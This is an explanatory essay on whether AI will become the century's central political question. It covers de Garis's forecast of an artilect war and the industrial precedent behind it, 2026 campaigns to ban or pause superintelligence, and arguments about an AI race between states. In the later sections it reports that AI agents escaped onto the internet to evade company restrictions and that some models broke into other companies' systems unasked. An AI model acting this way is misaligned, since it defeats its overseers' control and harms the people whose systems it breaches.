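# Will machine intelligence become the central political question of the century?

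## The claim and the industrial precedent behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do work that otherwise requires human thought. Some AI researchers have long argued that success would reorganise politics as thoroughly as industrial machinery did. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who later ran artificial-brain projects in Japan and China, made a strong version of this argument in 1989, claiming that machine intelligence itself would be the central issue of twenty-first-century politics. Many people who agree that AI will strongly affect politics instead expect the main dispute to be over which state controls the strongest machines, or over who owns them and whose labour stays in demand. Others expect AI to remain one issue among many.

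De Garis (1989) predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that technology would produce computers with as many artificial neurons as the human brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would learn to use that capacity in brainlike ways within two. He thought it likely that one question would then dominate global politics: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called a machine far more intelligent than any human an artilect, short for artificial intellect, and pleaded for a world conference on the subject. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989, compared the factions he foresaw with the capitalists and communists of the twentieth century.

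By 2008, in *The Artilect War*, de Garis treated as certain what he had earlier called likely, and the question had become whether humanity should build artilects at all. He expected a major war between "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. He explicitly called the question of whether to build artilects the equivalent of "Who should own capital?", which he said had dominated global politics in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and led to the split between capitalism and communism and to the Cold War. Capital here means the machines, buildings and money used in production.

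De Garis states the industrial parallel in a single sentence and offers no evidence for it. Yet it is the paper's only precedent for his main assumption, that one question arising from technology can organise politics for generations.

### What makes a political question central

A political question is central if it organises lasting conflict within or between states, so that people come to fight over other issues in terms of that question. An issue can be important without being central. Americans fought over the prohibition of alcohol for decades and amended their constitution twice because of it, but they kept voting for the same two parties afterwards.

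Three tests help to tell the difference. An issue meets the *party test* if it shapes lasting divisions between parties inside states. It meets the *power test* if it shapes the balance of power between states. It meets the *conflict test* if governments and movements openly fight or bargain over it. An issue can meet one test without meeting the others. For example, a better naval gun may alter the balance of power without dividing voters in any country. De Garis's 2008 scenario would meet all three, since he foresaw Cosmist and Terran parties, a race between the Chinese and American defence ministries, and violence in the streets before the war.

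### From Watt's engine to the Cold War

In 1769 James Watt patented a steam engine that burned far less coal than earlier ones, and over the following decades British manufacturers used steam in mines, mills and foundries. At first, workers who resisted mostly disputed whether employers should use machines at all. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed them, and riots by people who had lost their jobs became frequent, as the economist Andrea Maneschi recounts. Machinery therefore met the conflict test early, if only locally. Marx later remarked that workers needed time and experience before they stopped attacking the machines and began to attack the way capital used them. The ownership question grew out of that change. De Garis's question, whether to build artilects, looks more like the early dispute over using machines, which faded, than the lasting one over ownership, although nobody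 feared that the early machines would replace the human species.

Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, publicly changed his mind about machines. He had thought labour-saving machinery good for every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he called the substitution of machines for labour "often very injurious" to labourers. The chapter has since attracted the attention of many economists (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*).

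Ricardo illustrates his argument with a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year to support workers, who produce goods worth £15,000. His profit is the £2,000 difference, or ten per cent of his capital. Suppose that for one year he sets half his workers to building a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. After he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left to employ workers the following year, down from £13,000. As long as the machine keeps earning him £2,000, he has no reason to mind that yearly output has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500. Ricardo admitted he had earlier been wrong to suppose that the income of owners and the fund that supports workers must rise together.

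He did not want to stop the machines. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually, and that larger real incomes for owners lead to new savings, which in time employ more people. He also argued that a state that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose the demand for labour altogether.

In *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels turned the conflict of interest into a theory of how a party forms. Machinery, they argued, wipes out the differences between kinds of labour and pushes wages towards one low level, so that ever more workers share the same position. These workers form unions to defend their pay. Railways bring distant workers into contact, local disputes merge into a national struggle, and the class organises itself as a political party. Marx and Engels summed up the programme as "Abolition of private property", meaning the property of capitalists,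 and wanted a workers' state to take over the instruments of production.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician with the opposite sympathies, had made a similar forecast a few months earlier. *Recollections of Alexis de Tocqueville* reproduces a manifesto that he drafted for parliamentary friends in October 1847 and never issued. He wrote that politics would soon narrow to a struggle between those who have and those who have not, that "property will form the great field of battle", and that great parties would return. In January 1848 he warned the Chamber of Deputies that a revolution was coming. The majority answered with ironical cheers, and the revolution broke out the next month. In a passage reprinted by Liberty Fund, he describes finding a hundred thousand armed and unemployed workmen in Paris that May, and a society split in two by property.

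This prediction has the same form as de Garis's, and a good part of it came true. But Tocqueville based it on the spread of equality rather than on industrial machinery. The French Revolution had abolished every privilege except landed property, and he thought a society accustomed to equality would not leave that one alone. If he was right, democracy did as much as steam power to make ownership a political question.

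Lasting parties formed later still. In 1875 two German workers' parties merged into what became the Social Democratic Party, which adopted a programme of social ownership in 1891. British unions and socialist societies founded the forerunner of the Labour Party in 1900. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, and within a year they decreed the nationalisation of large industry. From then on a great power was committed to public ownership of capital, and from the late 1940s the United States and the Soviet Union led rival blocs of states that disagreed over who should own it.

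| Year | Step | Years after Watt's patent |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Watt patents his steam engine | 0 |
| 1821 | Ricardo publishes his chapter on machinery | 52 |
| 1848 | Marx and Engels publish their manifesto | 79 |
| 1875 | German workers' parties merge | 106 |
| 1900 | British unions and socialists found Labour's forerunner | 131 |
| 1917 | The Bolsheviks take power in Russia | 148 |
| 1947 | The United States commits itself to containing communism | 178 |

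Emanuele and Marino (2025) measured the later part of this delay in *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*. They scored 353 elections in 17 West European countries between 1870 and 1967 on an index from 0 to 100. A division, such as workers against owners, scores high when the weaker side's parties win many votes and few voters switch sides between elections. With differences between countries held constant, the index for class was about 60 points lower in the 1870s and 1880s than in the 1920s. The gap was 42 points in the 1890s, 22 in the 1900s and 9 in the 1910s. So the first lasting socialist parties appeared about a century after the engine, and they took about another half century to approach full strength.

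The delay partly reflects how slowly governments extended the franchise, because the index counts votes and many workers had none in the 1870s. Most of the 17 countries also industrialised well after Britain, so measuring from 1769 overstates the delay for Germany and even more for Sweden.

### Where the owner–worker division comes from

In political science, a *cleavage* is a lasting social division that parties and organisations build on. The classic account, *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (Lipset and Rokkan, 1967), traces the party systems of Western Europe to four cleavages. Two arose from the building of centralised states, which the paper calls the National Revolution. One set the nation's central culture against provinces with their own language, religion or ethnic identity, and the other set the state against the privileges of the Church, above all over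 control of schools. The Industrial Revolution added two more, one between landed interests and industrial entrepreneurs, and one between owners and employers on one side and tenants, labourers and workers on the other.

Only the owner–worker cleavage appeared everywhere. Wage-earners resented their conditions and insecure contracts, and many felt socially cut off from their employers. In every country of Europe they built unions and then socialist parties. Lipset and Rokkan noted that no conflict becomes a party contest by itself. A movement must pass four thresholds: the authorities must accept protest as legitimate, its supporters must have the vote, the electoral rules must let it win seats without joining an older party, and a majority must be able to change things once it has won. Workers met high barriers at each stage, and where governments tried to repress them, they withdrew from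 the wider society. After the Russian Revolution, Communists came to look like agents of a foreign conspiracy, and several countries came close to civil war in the 1920s and 1930s. The bitterness eased after 1945, partly because workers' parties now had a share of local and national government.

Later data confirm how widespread this cleavage was. Emanuele and Marino found class parties in all 17 countries, church parties in 14, rural parties in 13 and parties of the periphery in nine. Between 1920 and 1967 the class index averaged 73, against 31.5 for church and state, 28.2 for town and country and 12 for centre and periphery. The larger and more homogeneous the industrial working class, the higher the class index. Lipset and Rokkan held that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, but Emanuele and Marino corrected this, finding that the class index rose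 by almost 13 points between those decades. By this measure the ownership question reached its greatest electoral strength in the mid-twentieth century, nearly two hundred years after Watt.

No large socialist party took root in the United States, but industry still changed the country's politics. *The missing politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, from the Stanford History Department, credits industrial capitalism with the outlines of the modern American order, from the presidency to the eight-hour day. It also lists the reform movements that tried to tame industrial capitalism, including Theodore Roosevelt's Bull Moose Party. Americans fought mainly over how far government should restrain the owners of industry, and rarely over whether they should own it. The paper asks why the response to digital media and AI has been so passive. European workers took a long time to form parties,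 so this early passivity is weak evidence either way.

### Ownership at home and strength abroad

The question "Who should own capital?" combines two disputes that were mostly separate in the past. Within countries, people disputed who should own the machines and receive the income from them. Between countries, governments competed to have more and better machines, because armies and navies increasingly depended on what factories could produce. How a country settled the domestic dispute did not determine its strength abroad. Britain and Germany both had private ownership before 1914, and they became rivals as German industry caught up. The Soviet Union had already abolished private ownership of industry when it set out to match the heavy industry of the capitalist powers.

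Ownership therefore meets the party and conflict tests, while industrial strength meets the power test. The Cold War was unusual because the blocs that disagreed about ownership also formed around the two strongest military powers. De Garis took his example from that period and applied it to two centuries of history.

Both disputes involve competition between countries. Ricardo argued against discouraging machinery because other countries would go on using it, so competition abroad limited what a government could safely decide at home. In his 1990 essay, de Garis reasoned in the same way about artilects. He expected military powers to say that they could not risk stopping, in case the other side built smarter soldier robots.

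### Nationalism, empire and religion

A more basic objection is that capital was not the central question either. Lipset and Rokkan themselves judged that the French Revolution, not the industrial one, produced "the deepest and the bitterest oppositions". The fight between state and Church over schools, marriage and morals led to mass parties of religious defence, which held the loyalty of a remarkably high proportion of churchgoing workers and set up their own unions, newspapers and sports clubs. In the Netherlands, Protestants, Catholics and the secular population lived in separate networks of institutions for close to a century. Differences between countries' party systems also come mainly from the three older cleavages, while the owner–worker cleavage, which arrived last, made the systems more alike.

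The objection is even stronger when applied to conflicts between states. Marx and Engels wrote in 1848 that national differences and antagonisms were vanishing daily, and that the supremacy of the proletariat would make them vanish faster. In August 1914 the socialist parties of Germany and France voted to fund the war between their countries. The powers that began that war all had economies based on private property. In the Second World War the Soviet Union fought alongside Britain and the United States, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops, both under Communist governments, shot at each other across a border river. The end of the European empires redrew the map of Asia and Africa, and most of the people who brought it about were fighting above all for self-rule.

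De Garis has a partial answer. After 1917, and especially after 1945, people did frame other conflicts as part of the ownership question. Anti-colonial movements sought weapons and money from one bloc or the other, and Washington and Moscow judged distant civil wars by which system the winner would adopt. The question was nearly as central as he says for perhaps seventy years. But his description fails for the nineteenth century, when the national and religious questions did more to divide states and voters.

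The parallel supports a narrower claim than the one he made. Industrial technology enlarged a class of people with a common grievance, and their conflict with the owners became the most widespread division in European party politics. For part of the twentieth century, it also divided the great powers. It never displaced nation or religion as a source of political division, and parties took a century to organise around it. This precedent makes it reasonable to think that AI could become a central political question, but gives little support to the idea that it must become the only one.

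The timing is harder to carry over. If the lag were as long as the industrial one and began with the AI systems of the 2010s, the first lasting parties would appear in the 2110s. But the barriers that held workers back are mostly lower now, at least in democracies: nearly every adult can vote, unions and parties already exist, and a new movement need not wait for permission to protest. The subject of the dispute may matter too. Lipset and Rokkan mention a common view that divisions over morals and human destiny strain political systems more than divisions over wages, prices and ownership, on which people can bargain. De Garis's question is plainly about human destiny. They add that this view leaves unsolved the harder problem of when such a division takes hold.

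### AI in December 2026

De Garis's two generations end sometime in the 2040s. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can work unsupervised for long stretches and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved open mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. The strongest systems still do much ordinary professional work worse than a good employee would, and their developers cannot reliably ensure that they do what people intend. None is superintelligent in the usual sense of surpassing humans at nearly all intellectual work.

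## The view that politics will divide over whether to build superhuman machines

De Garis expected politics to divide over superintelligence before it existed. In an interview with Vice he rejected the *Terminator* scenario, in which humans fight machines, because people would become alarmed well before the machines were that clever. He feared a war between people who disagreed about whether to keep building such machines. His prediction therefore requires only that the public believe they are possible and near, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies were telling the public that they are.

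### From faster computers to an artilect war

De Garis's argument in his 2008 paper starts with hardware. Engineers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip every year or two for over forty years, and he extended this trend, Moore's law, to predict that a device would store one bit of information on a single atom in about 2020. A handheld object contains some 10²⁴ atoms, and he supposed that each could switch in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. He put the result at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second, though his figures multiply to 10³⁹; the difference doesn't affect his argument. He estimated the human brain's rate at 10¹⁶ bits per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections per neuron and 10 bits per second per connection. A handheld machine would then process information 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain, and an asteroid-sized machine 10³⁶ times as fast.

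He admitted that speed alone does not make a machine intelligent. The best supercomputers of 2008 came close to his estimate of the brain's speed but were far less intelligent than a person. He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain's circuits work, which molecule-sized robots would help neuroscientists discover. Because nobody could design so complex a machine by hand, he expected builders to use genetic algorithms, which vary a design at random, keep the versions that perform best and vary those again.

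This method is de Garis's main reason for thinking that nobody can guarantee how an artilect will behave. An engineer who keeps a design because it performs well does not learn from that why it works. A machine that can redesign itself might also change whatever moral rules its makers gave it. De Garis imagines artilects that come to regard people as pests, but he thinks they could also harm people without being hostile. He told Vice that they might remove the oxygen from the air because it was bad for their circuits, with no more concern for people than a person walking across a carpet has for the bacteria underfoot. He does not estimate the probability of any of these outcomes.

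On this view, artificial brains would become the world's largest industry, and the race between defence ministries would add to the pressure to keep improving them. The machines would get a little cleverer every year, until people who lived among them began to ask whether there should be an upper limit on their intelligence. The debate would spread from specialists to the public, and parties would form. The conflict would then escalate to assassinations of company heads, arson at robot factories and finally war.

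The political conflict requires two of these steps both to be true. Few people would oppose building the machines if builders could guarantee how the machines would behave, and opponents would win easily if nothing were driving construction.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

The Cosmists' reasons are close to religious. Humans live about eighty years in a universe billions of years old, with a trillion trillion stars, and Cosmists want minds that can travel through it and understand it. De Garis expects most of them to have given up traditional religion and to find a substitute in building gods, which they see as the next step in evolution. They also argue that people will build artilects whatever anyone decides, because curiosity is in our genes. That forecast gives no reason to welcome the result.

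Terrans want above all to keep the human species alive. De Garis thinks they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of deaths. They would also be horrified at the thought of their children turning into something alien, and angry that the Cosmists were gambling with other people's lives as well as their own. Their last argument is that humans could not beat artilects once they existed, so Terrans who mean to fight must strike before then.

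The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this will end the dispute, because everyone could become an artilect. De Garis doubts it. He calculates that a single grain of sand, if engineers could use every atom in it, would have roughly a billion times the computing power of a human brain, and he told Vice that a baby who received such a grain would no longer be human. Terrans would therefore see an advanced Cyborg as just another artilect, and seeing more of them in daily life would bring the first strike closer.

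De Garis did not wholeheartedly belong to either main camp. He was building an artificial brain in China with a budget of 3 million yuan. He thought it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at its present "puny" level, but he also said he feared for his grandchildren.

He usually ended his talks with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He reports results of around 50/50, 60/40 and 40/60, and reasons that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. The votes are weak evidence, because the audiences had come to hear a talk on the subject and he does not say how many votes he held or how many people took part. They do suggest that people who have just heard both cases can divide evenly. Opinion polls would not pick this up, because they put short questions to people who may never have considered the matter.

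### How the predictions have fared

The hardware forecast was wrong. A phone with a terabyte of storage holds about 10¹³ bits, roughly a hundred billion times fewer than de Garis expected a handheld device to hold by 2020. Ordinary processors run at a few billion cycles per second, far short of a quadrillion, largely because faster ones overheat. He foresaw the heat problem and hoped to solve it with reversible computing, which gives off very little heat because it avoids erasing information. Reversible computing is still experimental.

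He was also wrong about the method. He expected developers to copy the brain's circuits or breed machines with genetic algorithms, but they trained large networks on human writing and other data, adjusting billions of numbers to reduce the networks' errors. This produced the systems of 2026 on hardware far weaker than he thought necessary, so his mistake about chips is weak evidence against his timetable.

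His premise about conduct still holds despite the change of method, because developers who train a network do not write its behaviour any more than breeders do. Bernie Sanders's US Senate office reports in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and chooses examples that support his case, but Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems.

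There is also good evidence for momentum. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same in February, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Neither could bring about that condition alone. But the momentum can be resisted. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this a very substantial delay in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times reported in *'Beyond our control'* (2026).

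De Garis's social and political predictions have a mixed record:

| Prediction | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rival national agencies, on the model of NASA, build the machines | Private companies build the strongest ones |
| Artificial brains become the world's largest industry | Not yet, though investment is enormous |
| Clever household robots alarm the public | Software alarmed it first |
| The debate spreads from specialists to the public | Yes, at least in the United States and Britain |
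| Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form | None of any size, though some elected politicians now argue the Terran case |
| A global government exists by about 2050 | No sign of one |

### The campaigns to stop, pause or continue

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a short statement for anyone to sign. Its signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signers the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.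 More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the campaign in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Signers need not be Terrans, since someone who hopes to see superintelligence built in 2050, after decades of careful research, could also sign in good conscience.

A stricter demand has reached the US Congress. On 3 September 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".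 According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. On de Garis's figure for the brain, and counting each bit as an operation, that is about thirty years of one person's thinking. The House and Senate bills went to committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January 2027, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped to introduce the House bill, wants her party to put a pause at the top of its agenda from the first day.

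The effect of a ban would depend largely on how the law defined superintelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator could argue that some systems already on sale meet the first part of this definition, so it might outlaw existing products. The Standard describes a higher bar in the House bill, which covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. That bar would mainly affect what companies build next.

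Sanders has even raised the question that de Garis asked in 1989. In October 2026, he opened an essay in *The Atlantic* by asking whether humans should remain masters of the Earth or give way to another dominant species, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може загрожувати людству*.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks for less. On 30 November 2026 he urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, and one of its principles is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. He also warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, but he proposed no ban. Earlier in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI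 company", saying it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement does not mark out a Terran camp either.

Most of the companies that build the strongest systems do not make the Cosmist argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which also appeared on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI for the sake of scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and national security. They also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, for a reason a Terran could accept. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that fully shares human aims, might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to halt dangerous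 development temporarily. He also asked Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train the next ones. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence is arriving but that people should not accept a "handover" of society to it, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

These positions are still far from a ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts OpenAI, which describes raising its limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve, with Sanders, who would set a permanent ceiling. Investors have priced these companies expecting further breakthroughs, so a ceiling would cost them a great deal.

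A few powerful people do speak like Cosmists. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has long criticised those who welcome machine successors, says many people read the post the same way (*Would the Singularity Foment War?*, 2026). Altman wrote in 2017 that humans might start digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or might find a way to merge with the machines. The second possibility is the Cyborg position. In his 2026 essay he insists on human control, which is far from the first.

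### Does a lopsided public leave anything to divide over?

The main objection to de Garis is that hardly anyone takes the Cosmist side. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 81% of respondents called human control of AI very or extremely important. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with its statement, in which 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, according to figures a reader posted under plex's forum entry *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The institute campaigns for a prohibition and chose the questions, so its poll deserves less weight, but the results point the same way as AP-NORC's. A cleavage needs two sides with large followings. Political scientists call a question a valence issue when nearly everybody wants the same outcome, such as less corruption. Parties compete on such issues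 by claiming to be more competent, and voters do not sort themselves into lasting camps.

But people can easily agree on human control and still disagree about whether to build superhuman machines. Altman says that people must stay in control and wants to build superintelligence, while Sanders wants people to stay in control and would send its builders to prison. Donald Trump dismisses international guardrails altogether and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but even that is a claim that a human should be in charge. To find out whether a real division exists, a pollster would have to ask what people would give up. Someone who wants AI proved safe may reconsider if a ban also means waiting longer for a cancer treatment or letting another country build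 the machine first.

Defenders of de Garis's forecast can answer that the division will be between the public and the people building AI. Sanders's *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought that people and organisations who represent their interests were leading AI development, and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. A political division can last even if one side is small. The owners of capital were always a small minority, but they stayed competitive in elections because many churchgoers and farmers voted against the socialists for reasons of their own. The builders of AI would need similar allies. They may find some among people who put winning the race with China first, as Trump does, and among shareholders, whose numbers grew in November when Anthropic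 held the largest initial public offering in history.

The division is hard to see in practice, which counts against this view. The builders themselves ask for limits, and their opponents come from across the political spectrum. The Future of Life Institute remarked on how unlikely it had seemed that Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, would sign the same letter. Party differences are already a little clearer in Congress, where the ban's leading sponsors are Democrats and an independent, and a Republican administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models. If the issue does become partisan in the United States, it may follow the existing party division rather than create a new one.

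A second answer is that it is too early to tell. De Garis expected parties to form only when the gap between people and the machines around them had become small, and in 2026 that gap is still obvious. This may be right, but it means that no poll taken today could count against the forecast. It also leaves open how daily use of AI would change people's views. De Garis thought that people would panic as they became familiar with the machines. But people who come to rely on AI for their income, medical care or company would lose something if it were banned, and might well vote to keep it. In that case the Cosmist side would gain a mass following after all, though most of these supporters would have no interest in its ambitions in space.

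### The forecast of war

De Garis's case for a war that kills billions rests on a chart. He plots about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, and extends the line to the late twenty-first century. Three points are too few to establish a trend, and even a real trend would show only how many people a great war might kill, not whether one is likely to be fought over artilects. The chart also has no point after 1945, although weapons that could kill enough people to continue the line have existed since then.

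The steps from argument to war also have little support. De Garis supposes that a global government will exist by mid-century and that the Terrans will seize it in a coup, then begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. But a movement that controlled a global government could pass a law and close the factories, so it would not need to kill anyone. Preventing superintelligence in 2026 would mean controlling a few companies and the supply of advanced chips. The Sanders bill relies on prison terms, international agreements and export controls, and the campaigns for a ban or a pause described above use petitions, bills and elections.

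He has continued to predict the war, but his account of how it begins has changed over the years. In an earlier version, which the programmer Hal Finney summarised on a mailing list from an interview in *Wired*, the Cosmists escape into space to build their artilects and the Terrans go after them to destroy them. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, contrasted this with the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed nearly the same technology and also expected machines to leave for space, but thought they would leave the Earth alone for some time. The technology alone therefore does not lead to war, which follows only if the Terrans judge that they must attack before it is too late.

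Two camps of similar size might fight a civil war, but a Cosmist camp of one person in twenty could not, unless it had an army behind it. De Garis expects it to have one, because he thinks the defence ministries of China and the United States will be strongholds of Cosmism. But soldiers who build the strongest machine they can because a rival is building one do not need a cosmic philosophy, and a government convinced that a foreign project might end the human species would have a motive to stop it by force. This is the most plausible way for his war to start, and it would be a more familiar kind of war, between states.

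## The view that the contest will be between states

People who expect governments to fight over AI usually agree with de Garis that machines will become far more capable than people, but they disagree with him about who the opposing sides will be. In their view, no government can let a rival build such machines first. Control of advanced AI would then determine the relative power of states, as coal, steel and factories once did.

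### From a remark by Putin to a strategy for superintelligence

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Putin, whose country had no leading AI company, added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly (AIwire 2017, *Putin*). That March, François Hollande, then president of France, had similarly predicted that the nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow" (Ifri, *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*).

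In July 2017 China's government published a plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, but most of it concerned industry, research and public services.

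None of these statements explained how leading in AI would make a country dominant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to explain this in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. The essay was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, and the superintelligence he expected to follow soon after. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

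In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) opposed such a project but agreed about the stakes. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. By September 2026 Donald Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

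### How a lead would become dominance

The economic argument is closest to the industrial precedent. A country that adds machines without adding workers eventually runs short of people to operate them, which slows its growth. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to remove this limit, because a capable system running on a chip can do a worker's job, and a country can buy or make chips much faster than it can raise workers. A country's economic power would then depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says growth of tens of percent a year is plausible once robots can do manual work too. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years.

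This mechanism requires no exotic weapon. OpenAI likewise argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. But the growth figure is a guess about an economy that nobody has seen, and sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they raise output.

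Aschenbrenner bases his military argument on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to prepare its defenses, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes this lopsided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

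The war is a weaker example than he suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's losses were so low because it had new technology and its opponent made serious mistakes, and that neither factor alone would have had the same effect. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A superior army cannot safely overrun a country that can answer with nuclear missiles, so the argument also requires that the leading state be able to disarm its rival. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

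Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could coerce its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their power grids, but they would keep their nuclear deterrents. With a "strategic monopoly", it could impose whatever terms it liked. The first seems much easier to reach, since AI models have already broken into companies' systems without anyone asking them to. Whether the second is possible is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that rivals could protect their missiles and submarines with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

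The third mechanism could turn a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and developers who run 10,000 copies of it, nominally equal to a million human researchers. Experiments would still need time and chips, so the overall gain would be much smaller, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year. They call this fully automated research an "intelligence recursion".

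If one country reaches that point six months before its rival, it will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rival gets there. The rival then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but those six months may be the difference between systems about as clever as people and systems far cleverer. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

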